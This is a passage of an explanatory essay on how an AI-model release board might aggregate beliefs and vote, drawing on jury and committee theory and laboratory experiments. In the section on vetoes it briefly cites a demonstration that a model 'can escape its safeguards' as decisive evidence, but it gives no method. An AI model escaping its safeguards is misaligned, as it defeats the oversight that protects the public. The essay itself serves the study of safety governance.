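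Dietrich still averages values in the ordinary way, and he requires the group to respect unanimity only when the members share all their beliefs. His rule would change the decision on A and B's model, because odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 0.75, and with a loss of 2.75 the expected value of release is +0.06. Geometric averaging also has a drawback for a safety board, since any member with nonzero weight can veto a release by making the extreme claim that the probability of safety is exactly zero, which makes the group's probability zero too.

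No averaging rule helps when members have separate evidence and haven't shared it. With the 80% signals and 0.9 threshold used earlier, two members who have each seen one "safe" signal would both hold the release. A board that averaged their beliefs would also hold it, even though the two signals together justify releasing. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance" and points out that the condition used by Gilboa and colleagues can still force a group to follow such an agreement. In a similar example from Mongin, two people privately draw balls from an urn, and their false agreement disappears when each learns the other's opinion.

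### Majority votes that break expected utility

Most boards vote rather than average their members' views, and majority voting can make a group inconsistent even when most of its members are consistent. Consider two choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, where the second choice is the same as the first except that every chance of winning is a quarter as large. Under expected utility, a person who picks the safer gamble in the first choice should also pick it in the second. Suppose one member of a three-person board picks the safer gamble both times, another picks the riskier one both times, and the third switches from safer to riskier. The majority picks the safer gamble first and the riskier one second, so the board violates expected utility even though two of its three members satisfy it.

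This can happen with an ordinary mix of people. If 30% of a population always picks the safer gamble, 30% always picks the riskier one and 40% switches in this way, 60% of individuals are consistent, but 57% of randomly chosen groups of three switch under majority rule. With other proportions, voting can make groups more consistent than their members.

The effect also appeared in an experiment in which 117 students chose between lotteries alone, then in groups of three, and then alone again. In choices of this type, the groups violated expected utility more often than individuals did. Simulated majority votes based on the students' first solo choices produced much the same pattern, so the voting itself seems to have been responsible. The shift did not last when the students went back to choosing alone. In other tasks, one lottery was demonstrably better than the other, but this was hard to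 recognise. Groups did better on these tasks when someone explained why, and their members kept doing better afterwards. Discussion might therefore help a board more with factual mistakes about a model than with differences in attitude to risk.

With three options, majority votes can be inconsistent even if every member's ranking is consistent. One member might rank a hold first, limited access second and full release third. Another might prefer limited access, then full release, then a hold. A third, who thinks limited access merely favours large customers, might prefer full release, then a hold, then limited access. Majorities then prefer a hold to limited access, limited access to full release, and full release to a hold, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

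### Settling the threshold before the vote

Do these results support giving the decision to one person? Only weakly. Mongin's theorem concerns one fixed set of opinions, and its "dictator" is simply a member whose ranking matches the group's. It gives no reason to hand that member the power to decide, and no way to choose who it should be. Gilboa and colleagues argue that nobody should use the impossibility results to justify ignoring minorities, because the results depend on respecting agreements that don't deserve it. A sole decider would make the board's choices consistent, but a company also wants them to be right, and consistency is a small part of that. (A separate argument for a sole decider, based on incentives, doesn't depend on these theorems.)

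The results better support having a policy fix how bad an unsafe release is, while the board assesses only the evidence. If every member applies the same values, the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem causes no trouble. The group can combine those values with a weighted average of the members' probabilities and will respect every unanimous judgement they make under the policy. The members also share a threshold, so the board can weight their votes by accuracy.

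The policy should set the ratio of loss to gain and derive the thresholds from it. Suppose the loss from a full release is set at 2.75 times the gain. The threshold is then 0.73 for the full release and 0.35 for the staged release, which has a fifth of the loss. With an average probability of 0.7, A and B's board would reject the full release and approve the staged one, based on the same view of the accident. The company should fix the ratio before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise members who want a particular outcome can argue for whichever threshold produces it.

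This arrangement would still block a full release that A and B both personally favour. That seems acceptable for a safety board, because most of the people an unsafe model could harm have no seat on it. If the policy's loss figure represents those people's interests, the members' private agreement shouldn't override it.

Setting the loss in a policy also moves much of the power to whoever writes the policy. If the members' average probability that the model is safe is 0.7, the board releases it if the policy sets the loss below about 2.3 and blocks it if the loss is higher. The people who run the tests have no special authority on how large the loss should be, so a company's directors or a government would be a more natural choice to set it. They would also have to define "safe", because a member who can decide what counts as serious harm can reopen the dispute about values.

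Members who dislike the policy can also distort their probabilities. If B thinks a loss of 2.75 is far too high, B can report 0.6 instead of 0.5, which raises the average to 0.75, and the release is approved. In a yes-or-no vote, other members couldn't see this distortion, because B could simply vote yes. Asking members to record a number and the evidence behind it would make the distortion easier to notice, particularly if a member's estimates always fall just on the side of the threshold that the member prefers.

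## Unanimity compared with majority rule plus a veto

Unanimity lets any one member stop a model, which seems to suit a board that fears false releases. On the board of five, with 80% signals and a shared threshold of 0.9, only 0.03% of unsafe models would get five yes votes if every member with an "unsafe" signal voted no. But Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that members can have good reason to vote against their own signals even when they all want the same thing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this to juries and found that a unanimity rule may lead them to convict many innocent defendants as well as acquit many guilty ones. In their model a conviction needs every juror's vote, so it corresponds to a release here. This literature concerns juries and international bodies,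 and applying it to AI models is an extension.

### Why a worried member might vote yes

Suppose one member ran the cyber-attack tests and got an "unsafe" signal. Under unanimity, her vote changes the outcome only if the other four all vote yes. If they vote honestly, four yes votes mean four "safe" signals, which put the odds that the model is safe at 256 to 1. Her own signal cuts those odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. That is above the 0.9 she requires for release, so she should vote yes despite her "unsafe" signal.

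Her colleagues can reason the same way. But if all five vote yes whatever they have seen, their votes carry no information. The member with the warning then has only her own signal, the odds are 1 to 4, and she should vote no. So neither honest voting nor automatic approval is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting from which no member could gain by deviating alone. In equilibrium, members with "safe" signals vote yes, and members with "unsafe" signals vote yes with some probability $s$ strictly between 0 and 1.

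To find $s$, start with the chance that any one member votes yes. It is $0.8+0.2s$ if the model is safe and $0.2+0.8s$ if it is unsafe. A member with a warning will mix between yes and no only if both are equally good, which requires the odds to be exactly 9 to 1 when the other four have voted yes:

$$\left(\frac{0.8+0.2s}{0.2+0.8s}\right)^4\times\frac14=9.$$

The fraction in brackets must equal the fourth root of 36, about 2.45, so $s=0.176$. Members with a warning therefore vote yes 17.6% of the time. A pivotal member with a "safe" signal faces odds of 144 to 1 in favor of safety, so she has no reason to vote no.

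For a board of $n$ members with accuracy $a$ and even prior odds, the same steps give

$$s=\frac{a-(1-a)r}{ar-(1-a)},\qquad r=\left(\frac{L}{g}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

If the formula gives a negative number, members who receive a warning always vote no. Everyone voting no regardless of the evidence is also an equilibrium, because a single yes wouldn't change the outcome, but researchers usually set it aside.

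This can happen even if no member decides at random. Some members might always trust a warning while others always discount it, which can look much the same from outside.

### How much damage it does

An unsafe model now gets through 0.46% of the time, about fourteen times as often as under honest voting. A safe one gets through 41% of the time, up from 33%. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

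| Threshold | Members with a warning who vote yes | Unsafe models released | Safe models released | Best k-of-n rule with honest votes: unsafe / safe models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.5% | 11.1% | 62.8% | Three of five: 5.8% / 94.2% |
| 0.75 | 33.2% | 2.2% | 48.8% | Three of five: 5.8% / 94.2% |
| 0.9 | 17.6% | 0.46% | 40.7% | Four of five: 0.67% / 73.7% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0.03% | 32.8% | Five of five: 0.03% / 32.8% |

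At a threshold of 0.5, unanimity releases almost twice as many unsafe models as simple majority and blocks more than six times as many safe ones. On a board of five, though, it releases more unsafe models than simple majority only if the threshold is below about 0.61, which is much lower than a safety board would choose. At 0.9, unanimity releases slightly fewer unsafe models than the four-of-five rule, but it blocks 59% of safe models, compared with 26%.

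Members who discount their warnings at 0.9 are partly correcting a rule that demands too much agreement, rather than being reckless. On the measure used earlier, where a false release counts as 9 and a false block as 1, their behaviour reduces the average loss under unanimity from 0.34 to 0.32. The average loss under the four-of-five rule is only 0.16, and honest voting is an equilibrium under that rule.

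At a threshold of 0.99, the distortion disappears. If a member with a warning learned that all four colleagues had "safe" signals, she would put the odds of safety at 64 to 1. She needs 99 to 1 to approve, so she votes no. The same happens at any threshold above 0.985, which is also where unanimity becomes the best rule for five equal members. The objection to unanimity therefore applies only where one ordinary warning shouldn't be enough to stop a release.

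Unanimity performs worse as the board grows. With twelve members and a threshold of 0.9, it releases 0.69% of unsafe models and only 35% of safe ones, while a seven-of-twelve rule would release 0.39% of unsafe models and 98% of safe ones. A company that enlarged its board to be more careful but kept unanimity would therefore make more errors of both kinds than it would under a bare majority. As the board grows without limit, the false release rate under unanimity approaches 0.84% rather than zero. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this failure to reach zero the "Jury Paradox".

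### What people do under unanimity

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They used jars in place of defendants and coloured balls in place of evidence. They varied whether a conviction needed a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

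*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compared several voting rules in 48 sessions at the University of Bonn, each with 18 students. In every round, a computer picked a Blue or a Red jar with equal probability, and each student privately saw one ball, which in the main version matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. The students then voted in groups of nine, without talking. Everyone in the group earned 100 points if the group chose the right jar and 10 if it didn't. Red was the status quo, so choosing Blue corresponds to a release and seeing a red ball to a warning. Each session lasted 50 rounds, and the results below come from the last 25, after the students had had time to learn.

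According to the theory, students with a red ball should vote for Blue 77% of the time under unanimity, but they did so 53% of the time. About 41% of students always voted for Blue when they had a red ball, and 31% never did. Those who never did may have been voting honestly while those who always did tried to compensate for them, though the experimenters also consider the possibility that people stick to one vote instead of alternating between the two.

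Because so many students used their power to block, the errors differed from what the theory predicted. With equilibrium voting, a group of nine would wrongly choose Blue in about 20% of the rounds in which the jar was Red. In the experiment, groups with a majority of red balls made almost no mistakes, but groups with a majority of blue balls did much worse. With five blue balls and four red, groups chose correctly only 4% of the time, against a prediction of more than 30%. Overall, groups picked the wrong jar in 38.3% of rounds, compared with a predicted 34.0%. Bouton and colleagues report that the excess blocking fits the findings of Guarnaschelli and colleagues, who could explain some of the departures with a version of the theory in which people make more mistakes when they lose little by them.

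Some people do vote yes despite a warning, as the theory predicts, but in this experiment enough others voted no to prevent nearly all the false releases it predicts. The main practical drawback of unanimity is probably that it blocks safe models. That might reassure a very cautious company, but a board that blocks most safe models will come under pressure to change or bypass its rule.

### Separating "no" from "veto"

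Under unanimity, a member with a mild concern cannot register it without stopping the release. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) proposes a ballot with three options: yes, no and veto. A proposal passes if at least $k$ members vote yes and nobody casts a veto. Any member can still block a release alone by casting a veto, but an ordinary no only means one fewer yes toward $k$.

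The model has two kinds of member. Members with common values want the proposal to pass if it is good and fail if it is bad, but none knows for certain which it is. Members with private values want it to fail whatever the evidence, for example because a treaty would hurt their country even if it helped everyone else. No member knows which kind the others are. Members with private values always veto, so the other members' votes matter only if no one with private values is present. The other members can therefore vote as if that were the case.

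Suppose that $k$ is four on the board of five and that every member wants only safe models released. If a member has an "unsafe" signal, voting no instead of yes changes the outcome only when exactly three of the other four have voted yes. The odds that the model is safe are 16 to 1 based on their signals, and 4 to 1 once hers is included. She needs 9 to 1 to support release, so she should vote no. She shouldn't veto, because a veto changes the outcome only when all four colleagues have voted yes, and the odds are then 64 to 1. Members with "safe" signals vote yes. The board therefore gets the same results as under the four-of-five rule, releasing 74% of safe models and 0.67% of unsafe ones, and every member can still block a release.

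The number of yes votes required has to suit the members' threshold for release. If the board required only three, a member with a "safe" signal would decide the outcome when the others split two against two. The odds of safety would then be 4 to 1, too low for her to release, so she would have reason to withhold her yes vote. Bouton and colleagues prove that, when members share a threshold, some value of $k$ always lets them use their combined evidence perfectly, but find that no single value is best for every kind of decision.

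In their introductory example, three members receive signals that are right two thirds of the time, and both errors are equally bad. Working through the equilibria, unanimity leads to the correct choice about 65% of the time and a majority with a veto about 74% of the time, the most that three such signals allow. (They say that unanimity gives the right decision about 88% of the time, which appears to be the first figure as a share of the second.)

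They also prove that no member would object to switching from unanimity to simple majority with a veto, even after seeing their own signal. Members with private values and members who received a warning can still veto, so they lose nothing. Members who received a favourable signal gain, because the group rejects fewer good proposals. The two rules perform equally well only when a single warning should outweigh favourable signals from everyone else.

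This depends on the members settling into the right equilibrium. If nobody else on the board of five ever uses the plain no, one member's plain no has the same effect as a yes, because the release still goes ahead with four yes votes. Members with a warning then have to choose between yes and a veto, as they do under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this outcome unlikely because it is unstable. Once some members with warnings start using the plain no, the others have reason to follow.

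The United Nations Security Council developed a similar rule through practice. Article 27 of the UN Charter seems to require all five permanent members to vote for a substantive resolution. But the Council doesn't count an abstention as a veto, and passes a resolution if at least nine of its fifteen members vote yes and no permanent member votes no. Bouton and colleagues cite a count in which 300 of the 1,068 resolutions passed between 1946 and 1997 lacked the support of every permanent member. In December 1973, one passed with all five abstaining. The Council's history can't show how good those decisions were.

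### The veto ballot in the laboratory

The Bonn experiment compared this ballot with unanimity and simple majority. In a second version of the experiment, 99% of the balls in the Blue jar and 70% of those in the Red jar were blue. A red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the Red jar, while eight blue balls together favoured the Blue jar by only 16 to 1, so a group of nine should choose Red if even one member has seen a red ball. The table gives the share of rounds in which groups chose the wrong jar.

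| Ballot | Both colours equally informative | One red ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| The same rule with different labels | 36.3% | 15.7% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Best possible use of the evidence | 9.9% | 6.3% |

When both colours were equally informative, the veto ballot cut mistakes to a third of their level under unanimity. Nearly all the improvement came from accepting Blue when most of the evidence favoured it. Students who saw a red ball voted a plain no 94.5% of the time and vetoed only 2.3% of the time. About 91% of them never used the veto. The few vetoes slightly increased mistakes, because a veto cast against a clear majority usually overturned a correct decision, but overall the results were statistically indistinguishable from those under simple majority.

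When one red ball was decisive, simple majority did badly, as expected. Of the students with a red ball, 84% vetoed, as they now needed to, but another 12% voted a plain no, which let the others outvote them. The overall difference between the veto ballot and unanimity was not statistically significant, but unanimity did significantly better in groups with five to eight blue balls. The plain no votes are worrying for a safety board, because a single tester with a decisive finding would need to use the veto.

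The most surprising result is in the second row of the table. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, pointed out that the veto rule is equivalent to unanimity with abstentions allowed and a minimum number of yes votes. The experimenters tried that wording, asking students to choose between "blue", "abstain" and "red", with a single "red" vote blocking the Blue jar. Only the labels had changed, but mistakes rose from 12.7% to 36.3%, almost as many as under unanimity. Students with a red ball now blocked 28% of the time, presumably because "red" looked like the obvious vote to them.

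Bouton and colleagues doubt that relabelling would mislead experienced voters such as diplomats on the Security Council. Members of a release board may be less experienced. The students had 25 rounds of feedback before the measured rounds began, while a board member might see only a few models a year and never learn whether a model the board held back was dangerous. A board that adopts this rule should call the options "yes", "no" and "veto", and keep the minimum number of yes votes. If worried members can abstain but there is no minimum, an abstention has the same effect as a yes, and the rule becomes unanimity again.

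### Does a release board need it?

Bouton and colleagues consider their rule relevant when members share some common aim, everyone must be able to block a change, and something prevents members from sharing information fully and honestly before the vote. A release board meets the first condition if its members all want safe models released and unsafe ones held. Whether it meets the third depends on what members can tell each other beforehand. If they have identical thresholds and discuss freely and honestly, unanimity can work as well as the veto ballot. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) also identifies conditions under which honest voting becomes an equilibrium once jurors can talk or a divided jury leads to a mistrial. A release board could adopt the equivalent of a mistrial by requiring unanimity for rejection as well as release, and testing again when members disagree. That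 could take many rounds, and Bouton and colleagues note that the result for mistrials assumes they have no downside.

The second condition is the hardest to justify. States insist on a veto because a decision could harm their vital interests, and they might refuse to join without one. A release board exists mainly to protect people outside it, so it doesn't need a voting rule that protects its members' private interests. If a member would lose from any release, or opposes new models on principle, the veto ballot lets that member block every model, just as unanimity does. The company should deal with this when it appoints the board.

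A better reason to let members veto is that one of them may find something that no evidence from the others could outweigh. On the board of five, four "safe" signals favor safety by at most 256 to 1, and release requires odds of 9 to 1. A finding therefore justifies a veto if it is more than about 28 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. An ordinary warning in this example is only 4 times as likely, so it justifies a vote against release but not a veto. A working demonstration that the model can escape its safeguards might well meet that threshold, whereas a general feeling of unease would not.

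If no member will ever have such a finding, the veto adds nothing to a plain four-of-five rule. If one might, adding the veto is better under Bouton and colleagues' theory, because members who vote well will use it only when they need it. In practice, even occasional unnecessary vetoes can block many safe models. If each of the five members independently vetoed 5% of models for reasons unrelated to safety, the share of safe models released would fall from 74% to 57%, while the share of unsafe models released would fall only from 0.67% to 0.52%.

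One possible safeguard is to require more than one veto to block a proposal. Bouton and colleagues suggest a rule under which a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and no more than $f$ members veto it. They only conjecture that this would work as well as their main rule, and they intend it to protect minorities larger than one. On a release board, it would prevent a single stubborn member from blocking everything, but a single member with decisive evidence could no longer stop a release either.

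The arithmetic for when to veto also assumes that the colleagues' signals are independent. If all four relied on the same flawed test, their yes votes might count for only 4 to 1, and even an ordinary warning should then stop the release. A member can't apply the arithmetic properly without knowing what her colleagues based their votes on.

The problem with unanimity can also return under the veto rule when members know that one of them is more cautious than the rest. Bouton and colleagues studied three members, each of whom might be more cautious than the others expected, and found that the veto ballot did better than unanimity at every point on a fine grid of possible accuracies and degrees of caution. But members of a real board usually know who is cautious. Suppose everyone knows that one of the five has a threshold of 0.99, while the rest stay at 0.9 and four yes votes are still required.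 If her colleagues vote honestly, she should veto on an "unsafe" signal and vote a plain no on a "safe" one, because she wants all five signals to be favourable. A release then needs a yes from all four colleagues. A colleague with a warning is pivotal only when the other three have voted yes and the cautious member hasn't vetoed, which again makes the odds 64 to 1 in favour of safety. That colleague therefore has reason to ignore the warning and vote yes, as under unanimity.

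It is also unclear how a universal veto affects how hard members look for evidence. In their 2014 version, Bouton and colleagues note that members have less reason to investigate if someone else is likely to veto anyway, but more reason if their own finding could be decisive. They leave the overall effect open. On a release board, this might be a reason to give a veto only to members whose work could plausibly produce a decisive finding, such as the person who runs the most dangerous tests, and an ordinary vote to everyone else.

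## What members tell each other before they vote

Members of a release board normally talk before they vote. If they shared everything they knew, a unanimity rule would lose most of its faults, because nobody would have to guess what a colleague's vote meant. Whether they speak honestly depends on how much their approval thresholds differ and on what the voting rule lets them do afterwards. The research concerns juries, hiring panels and expert committees, so applying it to decisions about AI models goes beyond what was studied.

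### A cautious member and a bold one

Suppose a board has two members. Clara thinks a false release is nine times as bad as a false block, so her threshold is 0.9. Boris thinks it is three times as bad, so his is 0.75. The prior odds are even, and the two have studied different tests. Their evidence now comes in every strength, so each has a private estimate, which is the probability of safety that their own evidence would justify. Every estimate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. (Its density is $2x$ for safe models and $2(1-x)$ for unsafe ones.)

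If they shared these estimates honestly, they could multiply the odds. Estimates of 0.8 from Boris (4 to 1) and 0.6 from Clara (1.5 to 1) would give combined odds of 6 to 1, so Boris would release the model and Clara would hold it. They would disagree only when the combined odds lie between 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, which happens for about 13% of models.

Li, Rosen and Suen, in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, show that even a limited conflict like this prevents full sharing. Suppose the board compromises and releases when the combined odds reach 5 to 1, and Clara reports honestly. With an estimate of 0.8, Boris wants a release whenever Clara's estimate is at least 0.43, but the rule requires it to be at least 0.56. If he reports 0.87 instead of 0.8, the requirement drops to the 0.43 he wants. Clara has the opposite incentive, and with an estimate of 0.8 she would report 0.69 if she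 thought Boris was honest.

### Why detailed evidence turns into a yes or a no

Li and colleagues prove that members with different thresholds can convey only broad categories of evidence, whatever reports they are permitted to make and whatever rule turns those reports into a decision. The proof assumes that the outcome involves no chance and that better evidence never turns a release into a hold.

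To see why, suppose a tiny change in either member's estimate could tip the decision. Boris will report honestly at that point only if he is indifferent between releasing and holding, since otherwise he would shade his report to get the outcome he prefers. The same is true of Clara. But Boris is indifferent at combined odds of 3 to 1 and Clara at 9 to 1, so they are never both indifferent at the same point. The decision can therefore depend only on which category each member's estimate falls into. A yes-or-no vote is the simplest such system, with two categories for each member.

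Exaggeration survives in the votes, though within limits. Suppose a release needs both votes, and let $o_B$ and $o_C$ be the odds at which Boris and Clara switch from no to yes. A vote matters only if the other member votes yes. With this evidence, a safe model gets a yes from someone with cutoff $o$ exactly $1+2o$ times as often as an unsafe one, so the cutoffs must satisfy

$$o_B(1+2o_C)=3,\qquad o_C(1+2o_B)=9.$$

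In the solution, Boris votes yes when his estimate is above 0.18, and Clara votes yes when hers is above 0.86. Two members with Boris's threshold would each use a cutoff of 0.50, and two with Clara's would each use 0.65. Pairing Boris with Clara moves their cutoffs further apart, because Boris lowers his to offset Clara's caution, which makes his yes less informative and gives Clara reason to raise hers. Their votes differ on 69% of models. Two members with the same threshold would differ on 35% to 38%, only because they had seen different evidence.

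The table compares several arrangements, with losses measured as before, except that a false release counts as 9 for Clara and 3 for Boris.

| Arrangement | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Average loss, Clara's measure | Average loss, Boris's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara decides alone | 19% | 1.0% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Boris decides alone | 44% | 6.3% | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Both must vote yes | 25% | 1.3% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
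| Either can approve | 48% | 5.5% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Full sharing, Clara's threshold | 44% | 1.6% | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Both members would prefer full sharing at Clara's threshold to a vote that needs both of them, but Boris would not report honestly under that arrangement. Both still do better when Boris's vote is also required than when Clara decides alone, and better when either can approve than when Boris decides alone. Li and colleagues prove that in their two-member committee, for any delegation to one member, some voting rule is better for both. Such a rule can still be worse for one member than never releasing anything. Clara's loss is 0.51 when either can approve, compared with 0.50 when nothing is released.

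More categories help if the thresholds are close. Li and colleagues show that letting members abstain reduces everyone's expected loss when an equilibrium with abstentions exists, but the improvement is less than 1% for Clara and Boris. A scale from 1 to 10 would be no better if they used only a few of its points. Li and colleagues also suggest fining members who vote for the side they are known to favour, which seems impractical for a safety board.

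A common threshold, set by policy, would reduce the loss much more. If Boris accepted Clara's threshold, the loss as she measures it would fall from 0.43 to 0.40 with plain yes-or-no votes, and to 0.36 once he had no reason to hide his estimate.

### How the voting rule changes the discussion

The most favourable result for unanimity comes from Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, which finds that unanimous verdicts produce fewer errors than any alternative rule when discussion leads jurors to vote honestly. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) explain that this condition holds when jurors first take a non-binding straw poll and would all agree once they knew all the evidence, because they then have no reason to lie in the poll.

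Members can meet this condition even if their thresholds differ. If Clara and Boris each had only one of the 80% signals used earlier, two "safe" signals would convince both of them and any other pair would convince neither, so they could speak freely. They conflict only when the evidence is detailed enough to fall between their thresholds. A board could avoid this conflict by circulating only pass-or-fail results, but it would lose the information in the detailed results.

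When members know they would sometimes disagree, no voting rule guarantees that they will be fully honest. The temptation to mislead is particularly strong under unanimity. What Boris says matters only if it persuades Clara to vote yes, and he risks nothing by overstating his evidence, because he can still vote no if hers turns out to be bad.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that majority rule can restore honesty if members are unsure of each other's thresholds. Take three members with 80% signals, each of whom might have Clara's threshold or Boris's. Three "safe" signals convince everyone, while two "safe" and one "unsafe" give a probability of 0.8, which convinces only the bold. Suppose a bold member has an "unsafe" signal and considers calling it "safe":

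- If both colleagues are cautious and have "safe" signals, the lie wins a release that he wants.
- If both are bold and have one "safe" signal between them, the lie makes them release a model that is only 20% likely to be safe. He doesn't want that, and under majority rule he can't stop it.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen's method, applied to these thresholds, shows that honesty is an equilibrium under majority rule if each member has a 46% to 82% chance of being cautious. Under unanimity, he could block the release himself, which removes the second danger, so he lies.

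Their general theorem is that unanimity supports full honesty only if it is common knowledge that members would never disagree on the same evidence. It assumes that every combination of evidence and thresholds is possible, some evidence would convince everybody, and all members agree on which way each piece of evidence points. They conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a discussion is incompatible with getting all the information out of them. If a company published each board member's threshold, it would remove the doubt about other members' thresholds that keeps a bold member honest.

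These results concern claims that nobody can check. If Boris has to circulate his test logs, he can exaggerate only his interpretation of them. Rich evidence may also help members share what they know. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement find in *Consistency and Communication in Committees* that full sharing is possible among members who care whether separate pieces of evidence fit together, even when those members might still disagree afterwards.

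In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allow any form of discussion and compare the full set of outcomes that each voting rule makes possible. On a board of five, the two-of-five, three-of-five and four-of-five rules all allow the same outcomes. The members can settle the decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. No single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently. The incentive to speak honestly therefore depends on how the group uses the information, not on the number of votes required. Unanimity allows no additional outcomes and sometimes fewer, because one member can still block an agreed yes.

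Gerardi and Yariv show that the result holds even if no member votes for a decision they dislike just because their vote doesn't matter. They assume that colleagues' evidence could change any member's mind in either direction, and that each member's own evidence is sometimes decisive for them. A member who opposes every release would violate the first assumption.

The theorem identifies only what could happen under each rule, so the rules may still perform differently. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* notes that discussion is not guaranteed to bring out all the private information. Gerardi and Yariv report that subjects in the jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues tended to reveal their evidence before voting, but less fully than the theory predicted. A company that chooses a four-of-five rule over a three-of-five rule for its effect on the votes should therefore check whether discussion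 already settles most cases before the vote.

### Advising someone with a higher threshold

On some boards Boris would only advise, and Clara would decide using both his report and her own evidence. Li and colleagues note that their model then becomes a version of Crawford and Sobel's well-known model, in which an expert reports to a decider with different preferences. In the equilibrium with two possible reports, Boris says "favourable" whenever his estimate is above 0.20. Clara releases if her own estimate is at least 0.86 after a "favourable" report, or at least 0.99 after an "unfavourable" one.

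Boris gives the same report at 0.25 as at 0.95, so his approval multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.5, while his disapproval divides them by about 9. Clara should therefore listen to him mainly for warnings. The arrangement gives a loss of 0.43 on her measure, about the same as when both vote and slightly better than the 0.45 she gets by ignoring him.

Now suppose Clara is a chief executive with no evidence of her own. Boris wants to recommend every model he rates at 0.75 or more, but on average those models have only an 87.5% chance of being safe. Clara needs 90%, so she ignores him and releases nothing. If she let him decide, her loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 on her measure. If she needed only 85%, she would follow all of his recommendations, and the result would be the same as if he had decided. When one adviser has all the evidence and the only choice is yes or no, the decider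 does no better by delegating than by hearing the advice and deciding herself.

That changes when the decision has many possible settings. Suppose the board has to choose what share of users gets access to a model. Only Boris knows the share that Clara would consider ideal, every share is equally likely beforehand, and he always wants 10 percentage points more than she does. In Crawford and Sobel's model, he can credibly tell her only whether her ideal is below or above 30%. She then chooses 15% or 65%, and her typical (root-mean-square) error is about 18 points. If she lets Boris choose, the error is always 10 points. She should let him choose as long as his bias is below about 29 points, because the bias then causes less error than the detail she loses when he only advises her. Someone deciding about safety may give large errors more weight than this calculation does, so Clara might let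 Boris choose but cap access.

Yes-or-no advice that fails with one adviser can work with more. *Voting to Persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2022) studies a committee whose members share a threshold and advise a stricter decider, who sees each vote but isn't bound by the result. Suppose two advisers with Boris's threshold report to Clara, who again has no evidence of her own. If she releases only when both say yes, each says yes above 0.50, and two yes votes give odds of 9 to 1, just enough for her. If one yes were enough for release, each adviser would say yes only above 0.81. But one yes and one no would then give odds of only 6.7 to 1, so Clara would refuse to release and the rule would fail.

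Wong and colleagues prove that if advisers can influence the decider at all, they can do so when she requires unanimity. The stricter she is, the more agreement she may have to demand. This advantage of unanimity is missing from the literature on voting committees, because a committee that makes the decision itself doesn't need to persuade anyone. However, the result depends on finely graded evidence, and Wong and colleagues get drastically different results with two-valued signals. In earlier models with two-valued signals, advisers can't persuade the decider if their conflict with her is too large, whatever the size of the committee.

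A second adviser whose threshold is closer to Boris's would serve Clara better than one who thinks as she does. Li and colleagues advise against choosing a like-minded second adviser because the first adviser would then report more strategically.

### Looking competent

The discussion so far assumes that members care only about whether the AI model is safe. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2005) assume that members also want to look competent. In the paper's theory, a competent member always reads the evidence correctly and an incompetent one guesses, so two competent members never disagree. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was right.

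Clara and Boris's signals, which are 80% accurate, fit this model if each member has a 60% chance of being competent. They release only when both signals are "safe", so outsiders can infer from a release that they agreed, and the public's estimate that each is competent rises to 71%. A hold might mean that they disagreed, so the estimate falls to 55%. A board that needs strong evidence to release therefore looks more competent when it releases than when it holds. With one signal of each kind, Boris would still want to release if being seen as certainly competent rather than certainly incompetent were worth more to him than about six times the gain from a safe release. For Clara, the threshold is about 25 times the gain.

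For AI models, members' concern for their reputations could easily have the opposite effect and lead them to block too much. An unsafe release may cause visible harm within weeks, while nobody may ever discover that a blocked model was safe. Visser and Swank assume that outsiders learn nothing about the outcome, which is therefore least plausible when the board approves an unsafe model, the error it fears most.

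Their finding that committees present a united front seems more likely to carry over. Once the board has decided, both members want outsiders to think they agreed all along, so their public statements and votes reveal little about what they knew. Visser and Swank cite a count showing that only 8% of votes on policy directives in the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee between 1966 and 1996 were dissents. They also quote a former member who said the committee should "close ranks in public". So a published unanimous vote to release a model is weak evidence that the reviewers had no doubts. According to an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025), a juror's dissent can even strengthen the case for conviction, because it shows that the other jurors weren't just following one another.

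Concern for reputation also affects the choice of voting rule. If members can't misrepresent their evidence, Visser and Swank favour unanimity, because it gives the decisive vote to the member who cares least about reputation. If they can, the best rule depends on who sits on the board. Suppose two of five members care little about their reputations and three care a lot. Under unanimity, the three exaggerate the case for release and their colleagues ignore them, so only two members' evidence counts. Under a three-of-five rule, the three speak honestly to one another and the other two understate the case, so the decision uses three members' evidence but leans too far towards release. Appointing a member who cares less about reputation can even make the decision worse. Suppose four members care a lot and one cares little, and a four-of-five rule is best because the four speak honestly under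 it. Replacing one of the four with someone who cares little makes a three-of-five rule best, and the decision uses only three members' evidence.

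## The case for one decider when an interested party supplies the evidence

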